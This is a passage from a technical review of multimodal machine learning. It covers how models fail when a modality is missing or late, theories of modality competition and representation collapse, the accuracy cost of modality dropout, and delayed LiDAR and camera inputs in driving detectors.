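They chose the layer by adding two standardised scores. The first is the mean angle. The second is how much further the layer's features lie towards the wrong class for examples the model gets wrong than for examples it gets right.

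The table compares the repair on SNLI-VE with retraining the model from scratch on both complete and text-only inputs. All scores are F1, measured without images.

| Architecture | Original | One-layer repair | Retrained | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, older encoders | 66.35 | 74.41 | 79.92 | 81.85 |
| CLIP-style, averaged features | 74.15 | 75.58 | 76.31 | 76.52 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.64 | 70.65 | 75.05 | 77.51 |

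For the cross-attention model, changing a single layer closed 52% of the unimodal gap and lowered the score on complete input by only 0.11. The same architecture gained 3.25 points on Hateful Memes and 1.41 on IU-XRay. But across all nine architectures on SNLI-VE, the average gain was only 2.0 points, compared with an average unimodal gap of 6.9, and BLIP-2 gained nothing.

Retraining closed between 64% and 91% of the unimodal gap, which confirms that most of the gap was learned and avoidable. The repair is quicker than retraining, at about five minutes for the cross-attention model, but it requires a trained text-only model, which took another 31 minutes. An engineer who has that model could switch to it when the images are missing and score 81.85 instead of 74.41. The repair makes more sense when there isn't room to store a second model.

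It is also doubtful whether the angle itself causes the harm. In one control, Sui and colleagues moved the same subspace towards the same target along a straight line instead of a geodesic. By their formula, this turns a 16° angle by 12.02° instead of 12.00°, and even for a 90° angle the difference would be only about 4°. The straight-line version scored 66.84 and the geodesic version 74.41. If only the angle mattered, these scores should have been nearly identical, so something else in the edit probably contributes. Choosing the layer by angle alone also gained less on IU-XRay, at 0.34 points compared with 0.72 for the feature score alone and 1.41 for the two together, although these differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

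### Modality competition

A model can also fail without images because it never learned to use the text properly. There are several theories about why a model trained on all the modalities together would underuse one of them.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that this happens in a simplified network. The network adds the outputs of two one-layer encoders, one for each modality, which start from random weights. Most examples contain a clear sign of the class in both modalities, but in a small fraction $\mu_r$, the sign in modality $r$ is too weak to be useful.

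Let $\Gamma_r$ measure how well the best-matching neuron for modality $r$ detects the sign of a given class. Early in training it grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_r \leftarrow \Gamma_r + \eta A_r\, \Gamma_r^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \geq 3$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate, $A_r$ depends on the strength of the signal, and $q$ comes from the shape of the neurons' response. Growth speeds up with size, so small differences in the random starting weights become enormous. With $q = 3$, equal signals and very small steps, a modality that starts at 0.11 reaches 10 when one that starts at 0.10 has only reached about 1. By then the leading modality classifies most of the training examples correctly, which leaves little error for the other to learn from. The stronger modality is more likely to win, but the weaker one always has some chance, and different classes can have different winners.

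If $p_r$ is the probability that modality $r$ wins, the test error of the joint network is about

$$p_1 \mu_1 + p_2 \mu_2$$

while a network trained on modality $r$ alone has an error of about $\mu_r$. With $\mu_1 = 2\%$, $\mu_2 = 6\%$ and $p_1 = 0.7$, the joint network has an error of 3.2%, worse than the 2% from the first modality alone. Losing the winning modality would be far worse, because the other encoder has barely changed from its random start.

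Huang and colleagues tested this on product classification from images and text. They froze the encoders from joint training and trained a new classifier on each one. These classifiers did worse than models trained on the same single modality from the start, and accuracy on some classes fell to zero.

Later experiments found similar neglect. In *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026), colour and depth images provided similar amounts of information when models trained on either alone, but one suppressed the other when models trained on both. *SiMO* (2026) reports that a camera-LiDAR detector did worse than its LiDAR-only version. It attributes this to the LiDAR branch learning first, because LiDAR gives 3D positions so directly.

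Sometimes every encoder in a multimodal network performs poorly. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tested a late-fusion network on an artificial three-modality version of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The encoder for the strongest modality reached 2.6% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for a network trained on that modality alone. The other two encoders reached only 6.7% and 6.4%. The network had apparently fitted its training data before any encoder had learned useful features.

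The theory fits the results of Sui and colleagues less well. It predicts that the joint network does no better than the best single modality, but their multimodal models beat the text-only models in 26 of 27 settings. It also predicts that losing a neglected modality does little harm, but their models evidently used both inputs and then failed to use the text properly when it was the only input, as in the earlier two-stream example. One likely reason for the difference is that their models started from pretrained encoders, which Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude from their theory.

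### Greedy learning

The theory of Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, is that a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the others. Their networks have one branch per modality, with connections between the branches. To measure how much branch 0 uses modality 1, they replace the signal from modality 1 with its average over the training data and calculate the relative loss of accuracy:

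$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0) - A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

Here $A(f_0)$ is the branch's accuracy with both signals, and $A(f_0')$ is its accuracy with the replacement. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour.

Depth might be more informative, so Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two identical copies of the same input. Many of these networks still relied much more on one copy than on the other. The copy they relied on more varied from run to run, and the imbalance averaged zero. Since each copy contains all the information, this imbalance must come entirely from training. With two different modalities, the networks consistently relied more on the same one. Differences in the data therefore influence which modality a network relies on, but training can produce a strong imbalance without them.

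They then tried to correct the imbalance by tracking how fast the network learned from each modality and adding training steps for the slower one. On a set of digits whose colours matched the answers in training but mostly not in testing, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 91.0%, although a network trained on the grey versions alone reached 99.1%. Accuracy on real data rose only slightly, from 90.1% to 91.4% on 3D objects and from 79.8% to 80.2% on gestures.

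Balancing the modalities during training may not be enough to make a model robust. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that learning from one modality early in training can leave a lasting bias that adjusting the gradients doesn't fully remove. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) adds that most balancing methods measure the imbalance from joint training, which the dominant modality has already distorted.

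Sui and colleagues tested OGM-GE, a balancing method that adjusts gradients during training. In all nine settings where they tried it, the model trained with OGM-GE did worse without images than the ordinary model, by 4.6 points on average. If text was the dominant modality, encouraging the model to learn more from images could have made it depend on them more. But OGM-GE also lowered every score on complete input, so it may just have suited these models badly.

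### Representation collapse

Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, trace the problem to the fusion layers, where a neuron often responds to features from several modalities. For $m$ modalities whose encoders have the same output size, their lower bound on the share of such neurons is $1 - 1/m$, which is 50% for two modalities and 80% for five.

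Suppose one neuron responds both to a useful feature of a patient's blood tests and to noise in the doctor's notes. Reducing the neuron's weight would suppress the noise but also lose the feature, so training keeps both. The noise then masks the useful information in the notes, and the network ends up not using them even though that information is still there. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that the network could separate the feature from the noise if it used more independent directions, but ordinary training tends to update the weights along only a few.

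The proposed remedy, explicit basis reallocation, trains each encoder to produce features that are useful for the task but whose modality a second network can't identify. Another layer then spreads the features over more directions. If a modality is missing, the model substitutes features from the most similar one available.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, with between 10% and 70% of the modalities missing. Applying the remedy to an earlier model, MUSE, raised its average AUROC for predicting deaths from 0.824 to 0.853, while the best earlier method scored 0.827. With no inputs deliberately removed, MUSE's score rose from 0.920 to 0.938. If the two tests are otherwise comparable, the loss from missing inputs shrank only from 0.097 to 0.085 for predicting deaths and stayed at 0.057 for predicting readmissions. The remedy therefore mostly improved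 accuracy in general. The central theorems also assume that every feature contributes the same amount of unique information about the answer, and the paper leaves open the more realistic case where the amounts differ.

### Telling the explanations apart

The share of the accuracy loss due to missing information varies too much to summarize in a single figure. It was about 30% for missing images across the 27 settings, 55% for missing text on Food-101, 76% for missing text in the three cross-attention models, and 91% for missing text in ViLT on Hateful Memes. The share due to what the model learned tends to be largest when the remaining modality is nearly sufficient for the task. Suitable training can also eliminate this part of the loss, as it did for the Grace-BEV driving detector.

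The learned part can itself have two causes. An encoder may never have learned the useful features of the surviving modality, as the theory of competition predicts, or the features may be there but the fusion layers misread them when the other modality is missing. To separate these, a researcher could freeze the text encoder after joint training, train a new classifier on its output alone and call its score $P$. The unimodal gap then splits into

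$$S(T,T) - S(TI,T) = \underbrace{S(T,T) - P}_{\text{never learned}} + \underbrace{P - S(TI,T)}_{\text{misread}}$$

The product-classification test by Huang and colleagues measured the neglect but not the misreading. Sui and colleagues didn't train such a classifier, but their repair gives a lower limit on the misreading in one model. It recovered 8.06 of the 15.50 points in the unimodal gap without changing the text encoder, so at least half of that gap came from misreading features the encoder had already learned.

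Representation collapse is harder to isolate because it affects both the fusion layers and the gradients that reach the encoders. The identical-copies experiment could be extended to test it by adding controlled amounts of noise to one copy. Collapse should grow with the noise, while competition from random starting weights should appear even without noise. Repeating the test with random and pretrained encoders would show whether pretraining prevents the model from neglecting a copy. Removing each copy in turn would directly measure the accuracy lost because of what the model learned, since the clean copy always contains everything the model needs.

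## Does robustness cost accuracy when every input is present?

Training on incomplete inputs would not be worthwhile for a system whose sensors rarely fail if it made the system less accurate when they all work. Some researchers argue that it does reduce accuracy, because every example without video teaches the model to rely less on video. Others report no loss, or even a gain, and attribute any loss that does occur to how the model was trained. The two-stream example helps explain why they disagree.

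### One rule for two situations

In that example, the first stream delivers $y + n$ and the second delivers $n$, where $y$ has a variance of 1 and $n$ a variance of 4. Suppose training replaces the second stream with zeros in a share $q$ of the examples. A linear model without an availability mask must use the same weights throughout. Its best choice is to multiply the difference between the streams by a factor $a$, which gives an average error of

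$$(1-a)^2 + 4qa^2$$

On complete input, the noise cancels and only the first term remains. Without the second stream, the noise stays in the estimate and adds $4a^2$. The average is smallest at $a = 1/(1+4q)$.

| Training examples without the second stream | Factor $a$ | Error, complete | Error, second stream missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.714 | 0.082 | 2.122 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
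| 90% | 0.217 | 0.612 | 0.802 |

Each model in the table is more robust than the one above it but less accurate on complete input. If the second stream is missing from a share $r$ of the inputs in use, the model trained on complete input has an average error of $4r$, and the model trained at 50% has an average error of $0.444 + 0.444r$. The model trained at 50% therefore has the lower error when $r$ is above 12.5%.

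A model that can switch rules avoids the trade-off. Let $m$ be 1 when the second stream is present and 0 when it is missing. The estimate

$$(0.2 + 0.8m)(y + n) - m\,n$$

has an error of 0 on complete input and 0.8 without the second stream, the lowest possible value in each case. Giving the linear model $m$ as a third input would not achieve this, because it could only add a constant to the estimate, and the best constant here is 0 either way. The mask has to multiply the other inputs, which takes a more flexible model.

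The training loss is $(1-q)$ times the loss on complete input plus $q$ times the loss on incomplete input. A model flexible enough to fit the two cases independently can minimise both losses at once, so the best solution does not depend on the share $q$. A real network can still lose accuracy on complete input if the same weights have to handle both cases, if it sees too few complete examples, or if training settles on a solution that makes little use of one modality.

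### Speech recognition with missing video

In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (2024), Dai, Chen and colleagues documented a clear loss of accuracy with every input present in Mandarin speech recognisers that use sound and video of the speaker's lips. Their recordings come from homes where several people chat with the television on, and about half of the test speech overlaps with other voices. They trained five recognisers with video dropout rates from 0 to 0.7 and tested each with 0% to 100% of the video frames replaced by zeros.

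The recogniser trained without dropout made the fewest errors on complete video, but its errors rose fastest as frames disappeared. Recognisers trained with higher dropout rates made more errors on complete video but fewer when most of it was missing. As the dropout rate increased, the curve of errors against missing frames flattened towards that of a sound-only recogniser, whose errors do not depend on the video.

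The audio-visual and sound-only transcripts also grew closer as the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.7. Even with complete video, the difference between them fell from more than 11% to 10.2%. Internal features became more similar too. But the transcript difference fell by only about one percentage point, so even the recogniser with the most dropout was far from a copy of the sound-only one.

Dai and colleagues explain the drift with their modality bias hypothesis. They divide the features that determine the output into sound-specific, video-specific and shared features. Dropping video during training increases the proportion of sound-specific features and reduces that of the other two. The recogniser then performs better when video is missing but benefits less from video when it is present.

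The hypothesis also implies that dropping the dominant modality, here the sound, should reduce the bias and slightly improve accuracy on complete input. One comparison only weakly supports this. The error rate on complete input was 22.00% for a method that dropped either all the video or all the sound, each with a probability of 25%, and 22.08% for a method that dropped only the video, with a probability of 50%.

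To detect whether robustness lowers accuracy when every input is present, a test must use recordings in which the video matters. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) removed the video from six recent audio-visual recognisers and found that their error rates on clean sound stayed close to those with both inputs, so a recogniser could ignore the video in that test and lose little accuracy. In the noisy home recordings, video lowered the error rate from 25.13% to 21.14%, so ignoring it could reduce accuracy more.

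### Distillation and adapters

To prevent the drift, Dai and colleagues use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The teacher is the recogniser trained on complete video. The student starts as a copy of it and receives clips with missing frames, while the teacher receives the same clips intact. The student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\text{KL}(S_{\text{teacher}}, S_{\text{student}}) + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speech}}$$

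where the first term measures how far the student's internal features are from the teacher's, after a softmax, and the second is the usual speech recognition loss. When the whole video is missing, the system also switches on adapters, small sets of extra weights in the sound branch, and skips the video branch and the fusion step.

The table gives the percentage of characters each recogniser got wrong. In a clip chosen for dropout, about half the video frames were blank.

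| Recogniser | Complete | 25% of video missing | 50% missing | All missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| No dropout | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 26.65 |
| Dropout in every clip | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 25.91 |
| Dropout in half the clips | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 25.64 |
| Same, starting from the no-dropout recogniser | 21.53 | 22.47 | 23.65 | 25.90 |
| Same, with distillation | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 25.45 |
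| Same, with distillation and adapters | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.94 |

Applying dropout to every clip raised the error rate on complete video by 2.12 points. Leaving half the clips intact reduced the increase to 0.58 points, so nearly three quarters of the original increase came from never showing the recogniser a complete clip. Distillation then lowered the error rate from 21.53% to 21.11%, about the same as the 21.14% of the recogniser trained without dropout. This comparison slightly favours the distilled student, because it had extra training on top of everything its teacher had learned. A recogniser trained without dropout for as long might have had an error rate below 21.14%.

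Like the mask in the two-stream example, the adapters give the system a separate rule for clips without video. They brought its error rate below that of the sound-only recogniser for the first time. Some of the improvement may come from more training data, because a small set of adapters trained without additional, artificially varied sound had an error rate of 25.35%.

Later work uses distillation in a similar way. *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026) averages the predictions from whichever modalities remain and trains that average to match both the correct answer and the prediction made using all the modalities together.

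### Sentiment analysis with missing words

Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* that making a model more robust need not reduce its accuracy when every input is present. They studied five models that judge sentiment from language, sound and video, on the datasets CMU-MOSI and the larger CMU-MOSEI. These models rely most on language. For one of them, MISA, removing language from the test data sharply lowered accuracy, while removing sound or video made no significant difference.

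They therefore replaced the language features with zeros in 15% of the training examples, added random noise to them in another 15%, and left the other 70% unchanged. The modality bias hypothesis predicts little or no loss of accuracy on complete inputs, because this training discourages reliance on the dominant modality rather than increasing it.

F1 on complete input fell slightly, by an average of 0.43 points across the ten combinations of model and dataset. It rose in four and fell in six, with changes ranging from −1.74 to +0.58 points. Each score is an average of only three runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But one model, MMIM, lost more than a point on both datasets.

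The training also did little to make the models robust to missing language. When 30% of the test examples had no language features, the ordinary models lost an average of 9.8 points and the specially trained ones lost 8.2. When the language features were noisy, training reduced the average loss from 9.0 points to 2.7. (These averages leave out MISA, whose results differ between the paper's tables.) Sound and video alone may contain too little information about sentiment for training to make much difference when language is missing.

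### Modalities without labelled examples

McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, also improved robustness without lowering accuracy on complete input, but mostly for a different kind of mismatch. Their models first learn from unlabelled clips with video, sound and text. They then learn a task from labelled clips that contain only a set $M_T$ of these modalities. If $p(M_E; M_T)$ is the score on a test with modalities $M_E$, the two measures are

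$$P(M_T) = \underset{M_E}{\text{avg}}\; p(M_E; M_T), \qquad R(M_T) = \min_{M_E}\, p(M_E; M_T)$$

$P$ is the average score over all possible sets of test modalities, and $R$ is the worst of those scores. The average can be high even when the model fails completely on one combination, so they report both.

They made two changes. In self-distillation, the model makes a prediction from the modalities in $M_T$ and then learns to make the same prediction from the others, using unlabelled clips. They also averaged the resulting weights with those of a model whose pretrained encoders had stayed fixed during the labelled training:

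$$\theta = 0.75\,\theta_{\text{distilled}} + 0.25\,\theta_{\text{fixed}}$$

Averaged over all choices of $M_T$, the two changes raised average performance on AudioSet, a collection of clips labelled with sound events, from 29.9 to 33.9 and worst-case performance from 13.8 to 22.8. When training and testing used the same modalities, the score rose from 25.6 to 30.0 for video alone and from 43.7 to 44.2 for video and sound. It stayed at 39.5 for sound alone and at 49.4 for all three modalities.

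Most of the gain came from tests with modalities that the labelled clips lacked. The average score rose from 15.1 to 26.3 when the test used only such modalities, but only from 31.2 to 31.3 when the test lacked a modality that the labelled clips had included. The unchanged score of 49.4 is also weak evidence that robustness does not reduce accuracy, because self-distillation has no other modality to train when the labelled clips already contain all three.

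### Keeping complete examples in training

A later experiment on separating voices compares training methods more cleanly. Korse, Elminshawi and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction*, trained networks to extract one person's speech from a recording of two people. The network always receives the recording, and it gets two cues about which person to extract: an earlier sample of their voice and video of their lips.

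Their dropout method gives each training example both cues, only the voice sample, or only the video, with equal probability. The alternative runs every example through the network in all three ways and averages the losses. The scores below show how much each method improved the sound, in decibels, for one version of the network.

| Training | Both cues | Voice sample only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
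| Both cues always present | 14.5 | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| Random dropout | 13.9 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| All three ways for every example | 14.6 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Separate network for each cue | – | 12.9 | 13.9 |

Random dropout lowered the score with both cues by 0.6 decibels, leaving the network no better than one trained on video alone. Running every example in all three ways removed this loss and kept nearly all the robustness, but it needed three passes per example. It was also more sensitive to how the network rescaled its internal features. With a different rescaling method, its score from the voice sample alone fell to 10.9, while random dropout stayed at 12.8. Korse and colleagues prefer random dropout because of this sensitivity.

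Training for robustness can lower scores on complete input even when the model also sees every complete example. When Sui and colleagues retrained their models on both complete and text-only versions of SNLI-VE, F1 on complete input fell by 0.94 points for the cross-attention model, 1.40 for the CLIP-style model and 0.53 for BLIP-2. They also tried adapting one layer of each finished model on text-only inputs alone, which lowered F1 on complete input by 1.62, 3.66 and 0.68 points respectively. Without images, this adaptation raised F1 by 6.02, 1.03 and 0.26 points, compared with 13.57, 2.16 and 4.41 for retraining.

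Medical data provide some evidence for using separate rules for different sets of available modalities. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025) generates a model to suit the modalities each patient has. When trained on complete data, this approach reached a balanced accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for a single model with modality dropout. The dropout model fell only to 0.44 when three quarters of the training cases were incomplete.

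### When dropout improves accuracy

Removing inputs during training, known as modality dropout, sometimes makes a model more accurate when every input is present. *MSNN-LINet* (2026) trained a network from scratch to classify indoor scenes from colour and depth images. Without modality dropout, the network reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, but on the test data it reached only 43.5% with both inputs, 15.0% with colour alone and 14.4% with depth alone. Three schedules of modality dropout all raised the test score with both inputs. They also raised the colour-only score to between 32% and 34% and the depth-only score to between 34% and 37%.

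This network had memorised its training data through combinations of colour and depth that did not carry over to new scenes. Dropout made those combinations unreliable, so the network had to learn useful features from each modality. Without dropout, it had used complete input poorly, so dropout had no useful combination to disrupt. Dai and colleagues' recogniser, by contrast, began with pretrained sound and video encoders and already combined them well.

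A moderate dropout rate can improve results. *MGPC* (2026) uses a partial scan, an image and text to fill in the unseen parts of 3D objects. Its results improved as the dropout rate rose to 0.5, then got worse at higher rates.

Dropout can also fail to stop a model from neglecting its weaker inputs. Shikada and colleagues trained a robot policy with random dropout, dropping vision, language and the robot's state equally often, but the policy still relied almost entirely on vision. It also did much worse than the ordinary policy when every input was present.

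Changing how the model weights its inputs can also limit the loss of accuracy when every input is present. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a driving system that estimates how reliable the camera is and gives doubtful image features less weight. The system performed about as well as a strong competitor on clean input, and it lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, while the competitor lost about 5.

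### How often an input must be missing

Where a cost remains, whether it is worth paying depends on how often the input fails. Let $c$ be the accuracy lost on complete input and $g$ the accuracy gained when the input is missing. Robust training improves the average if the share of inputs with the fault exceeds

$$r^\star = \frac{c}{c + g}$$

The same formula applies to training on delayed data. The table uses it to compare several of the methods above with ordinary training. It also includes *AffectVerse*, a model for recognising emotions from sound, video and text, which drops modalities 15% of the time.

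| Method | Cost, complete | Gain, input missing | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stream example, 50% dropout | 0.444 | 3.111 | 12.5% |
| Dai and colleagues, dropout in half the clips, all video missing | 0.58 | 1.01 | 36% |
| Korse and colleagues, random dropout, video missing | 0.6 | 9.5 | 6% |
| Sui and colleagues, cross-attention, retrained | 0.94 | 13.57 | 6% |
| Sui and colleagues, CLIP-style, retrained | 1.40 | 2.16 | 39% |
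| *AffectVerse*, 15% dropout | 0.57 | 2.66 | 18% |

*AffectVerse* also shows why the missing-modality gap is a poor guide to the best dropout rate. The gap was 5.12 points without dropout, about 1.9 at a rate of 15% and 0.66 at 30%, but accuracy on complete input fell by 0.57 points at 15% and by 1.95 at 30%. If these figures are averages over the same tests, accuracy with a missing modality was slightly lower at 30% than at 15%, so the gap shrank between those rates only because accuracy on complete input fell further.

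The break-even share treats every error as equally serious. A driverless car may lose its LiDAR in far fewer than 6% of frames, but missing a pedestrian in those frames could matter more than a slight loss of accuracy in the rest. If the car can reliably detect a LiDAR failure and has enough memory for a second set of weights, it can use the ordinary model when the input is complete and the robust one when the LiDAR fails.

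## Is a late input worse than none?

When a sample arrives late, a system can either use it or discard it and treat that modality as missing. Discarding it avoids combining data from different moments, but a LiDAR sweep from a tenth of a second ago still shows nearly everything around the car.

A late sample would not make an ideal model less accurate on average, because the model could always ignore it. Real models can be much less accurate with a late sample than without one, depending on their training and on whether they have information about the sample's age.

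### Old noise in the two-stream example

Suppose the second stream in the earlier example is late instead of missing. The first stream still delivers $y + n$, but the second delivers $n'$, an earlier value of the noise. Both $n$ and $n'$ have a variance of 4. Their correlation $\rho$ is close to 1 after a short delay and falls towards 0 as the delay grows.

A model trained on complete input treats $n'$ as fresh and subtracts it. Its estimate is $y + n - n'$, so its error is

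$$\mathbb{E}\big[(n - n')^2\big] = 4 + 4 - 8\rho = 8(1 - \rho)$$

Replacing the second stream with zeros gives an error of 4, so using the late value is worse than zero-filling when $\rho$ is below 0.5. The best predictor that uses only the first stream has an error of 0.8, so using the late value is worse than using this predictor when $\rho$ is below 0.9.

If the variables are normally distributed and the model knows $\rho$, it can do better. Its best guess of $n$ is $\rho n'$, which leaves noise with variance $v = 4(1 - \rho^2)$. The model subtracts $\rho n'$ from the first stream and multiplies the result by $1/(1+v)$, which gives an error of

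$$\frac{v}{1 + v}$$

Since $v$ is never more than 4, this error is never more than 0.8.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Late value used as fresh | Late value used with known $\rho$ | Dropped, zero-filled | Dropped, best single-stream predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 |

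If the correlation after a delay of $d$ seconds is $e^{-d}$, it falls to 0.9 after 105 ms and to 0.5 after 693 ms. A system with a good single-stream predictor should therefore stop treating the late value as current after about 105 ms, while a system that can only fill in zeros should continue until about 693 ms. Both limits would be half as long if the noise changed twice as fast.

Training on delayed inputs helps less if the model isn't told which inputs are late. Suppose half of the training examples are fresh and the other half have $\rho = 0.5$. The best linear model that isn't given each input's age has an error of 0.44 on the fresh examples and 0.83 on the late ones, and the late error is slightly worse than it would be without the stream. If the model were given the age, the errors would be 0 and 0.75.

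### A camera 100 milliseconds late

Fan and colleagues at Zoox compared using late images with dropping them in a detector that combines cameras, LiDAR and radar. The detector processes one camera's view at a time. It corrects the position of each LiDAR and radar point for the car's own movement, projects the points onto the image and fuses features from all three sensor types. Each point also has a timestamp offset, $T_C - T_i$, which is the image's capture time minus the point's.

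They simulated delays to teach the network what unusual offsets mean. They left the LiDAR data unchanged and shifted the image lookup time by a random amount of up to 0.1 seconds in either direction, so the nearest image could be one frame older or newer than the correct one. They shifted the radar data separately. The training set contained one such example for every 80 ordinary ones (1.25%). Because images were 0.1 seconds apart, only about a quarter of these examples should contain an older image, so the network learned to handle late images from roughly 0.3% of its training data.

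The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects detected). Both models received the timestamp offsets and were trained with modality dropout, but only one was also trained with delays.

| Camera input | Model | Cyclists | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Ordinary | 32.1% | 52.8% | 28.2% |
| On time | Trained on delays | 30.8% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
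| 100 ms late | Ordinary | 14.1% | 36.6% | 6.3% |
| 100 ms late | Trained on delays | 32.1% | 52.1% | 26.8% |
| Dropped | Ordinary | 30.9% | 52.9% | 30.1% |

For the ordinary model, a late image was much worse than no image. Training on delays recovered nearly all of the lost performance, but so did dropping the camera input, which required no such training.

The timestamp offsets gave the ordinary model little protection and may have contributed to its failure. Because the LiDAR's rotation triggers the cameras, the offsets of the points in view should normally be close to zero. A late image shifts all of them by a tenth of a second, to values that were rare or absent in the ordinary model's training data. Fan and colleagues did not report results for a version without the offsets, so the table doesn't show how much the offsets helped the model trained on delays.

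These scores are also a weak test of whether late images are useful, because even on-time images hardly raised F1. Without the camera, the ordinary model's score was 0.1 points higher for cars and 1.9 points higher for pedestrians. The camera helped the detector find objects but also led to more false detections. Dropping it lowered recall from 74.5% to 69.6% for cars and from 54.0% to 48.1% for cyclists. With late images, the model trained on delays had a recall of 73.7% for cars and 51.3% for cyclists, better than with no images. Its recall for pedestrians was 34.4%, lower than the 37.5% with no images. If missing an object is worse than a false alarm, late images were worth keeping for two of the three classes.

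Training worked best with about one delayed example per hundred ordinary ones. At about one in five, the model did worse on both late and punctual images. At a ratio of 1.25%, F1 on punctual images fell by 1.3 points for cyclists and 0.4 for cars. By the break-even formula from the previous section, the model trained this way does better overall than the ordinary model if images are late more than 6.7% of the time for cyclists and 2.5% for cars. For pedestrians, F1 on punctual images did not fall, so there is no loss to offset.

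### A LiDAR half a second late

Fan and colleagues report a much larger loss from dropping the LiDAR than from dropping the camera, but give no figures. Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) provide figures for nuScenes in *AsyncBEV*. They tested CMT, the detector that Park and colleagues used as the starting point for MoME, with LiDAR data up to half a second older than the images. The scores are mAP, and objects count as moving if they travel faster than 0.2 metres per second.

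| Input to CMT | All objects | Stationary | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.3 | 61.0 | 36.8 |
| Cameras only | 38.3 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| LiDAR 0.5 s late, used as fresh | 24.8 | 22.8 | 9.0 |
| Same, corrected for the car's own movement | 54.1 | 58.6 | 11.9 |
| Same, with training on delays instead | 63.0 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| Same, with AsyncBEV | 66.4 | 59.1 | 32.3 |

The old sweep was worse than no sweep when the detector used it as if it were current. Correcting it for the car's own movement made it much better than none overall, but only because the score on stationary objects rose nearly to its level with complete input. On moving objects, the corrected sweep was still worse than none. The corrected sweep also helped UniBEV, a second detector in the study, on stationary objects and hurt it on moving ones. UniBEV scored 50.0 on stationary objects and 11.4 on moving ones with the corrected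 sweep, compared with 27.1 and 13.1 with the cameras alone.

AsyncBEV, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, also corrects for the movement of other objects. From the camera and LiDAR features, a small network predicts a velocity for each cell of the bird's-eye-view map. Multiplying the velocity by the known delay gives the distance to move the old features:

$$\text{displacement} = \text{predicted velocity} \times \Delta t$$

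The displacement is zero when the delay is zero, whatever velocity the network predicts, so the correction can't harm on-time data. With the rest of CMT frozen, the score on complete input was 70.5, compared with 70.3 for the original. Retraining the detection head as well, as in the table, improved the results on late data but lowered the score on complete input to 69.8. In UniBEV, a version that predicted the displacement directly, with the delay as an input, did worse on both complete and late data.

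Correcting for the delay matters more than how long it is. CMT's overall nuScenes score, which also counts errors in size, heading and speed, was higher with a sweep 500 ms old and AsyncBEV than with a sweep 50 ms old and no AsyncBEV.

Wang and colleagues also tried Zoox's timestamp offsets in CMT. With a half-second delay, this version scored 61.3, slightly below the 63.0 from training on delays without the offsets. This seems to contradict the two-stream example, where knowing an input's age helps, but the researchers kept the pretrained encoders frozen, so the encoder that reads the offsets presumably couldn't learn what the unfamiliar values meant. CMT may also have inferred the delay from the mismatch between the points and the images.

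Late camera images did much less harm. With images half a second old and current LiDAR data, CMT scored 61.2, compared with 61.7 from LiDAR alone, and UniBEV scored 56.1 in both cases. Using the old images as if they were current therefore gave about the same results as using no images. AsyncBEV made the old images useful again, raising the scores to 69.1 for CMT and 61.5 for UniBEV.

In all these tests, one sensor was late by a known amount and the other was on time. Wang and colleagues had to create the delays by substituting older data, because badly synchronised scenes had already been removed from nuScenes.

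### Models that cannot do without the sensor

Discarding a late sensor's input is only an option if the model works without it. *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), which introduced CMT, compares a version trained on complete input with one trained with whole sensors masked. The first version scored 0.0 mAP using only the cameras, while the second scored 38.3. For the first version, using a LiDAR sweep half a second old would be better than discarding it, if the sweep was still at all useful.

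Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, tested delayed and missing data in two vehicle-tracking systems, JMODT and DFMOT. They measured tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false detections and identity mix-ups) to real objects. With the LiDAR 0.3 seconds late, the systems kept about 40% of their normal accuracy, and with the camera that late, they kept 80% to 90%. With no LiDAR data, they kept none of it. With no camera data, JMODT kept 13% and DFMOT kept none. Late data was better than missing data in all four comparisons because neither system could track well without both sensors.

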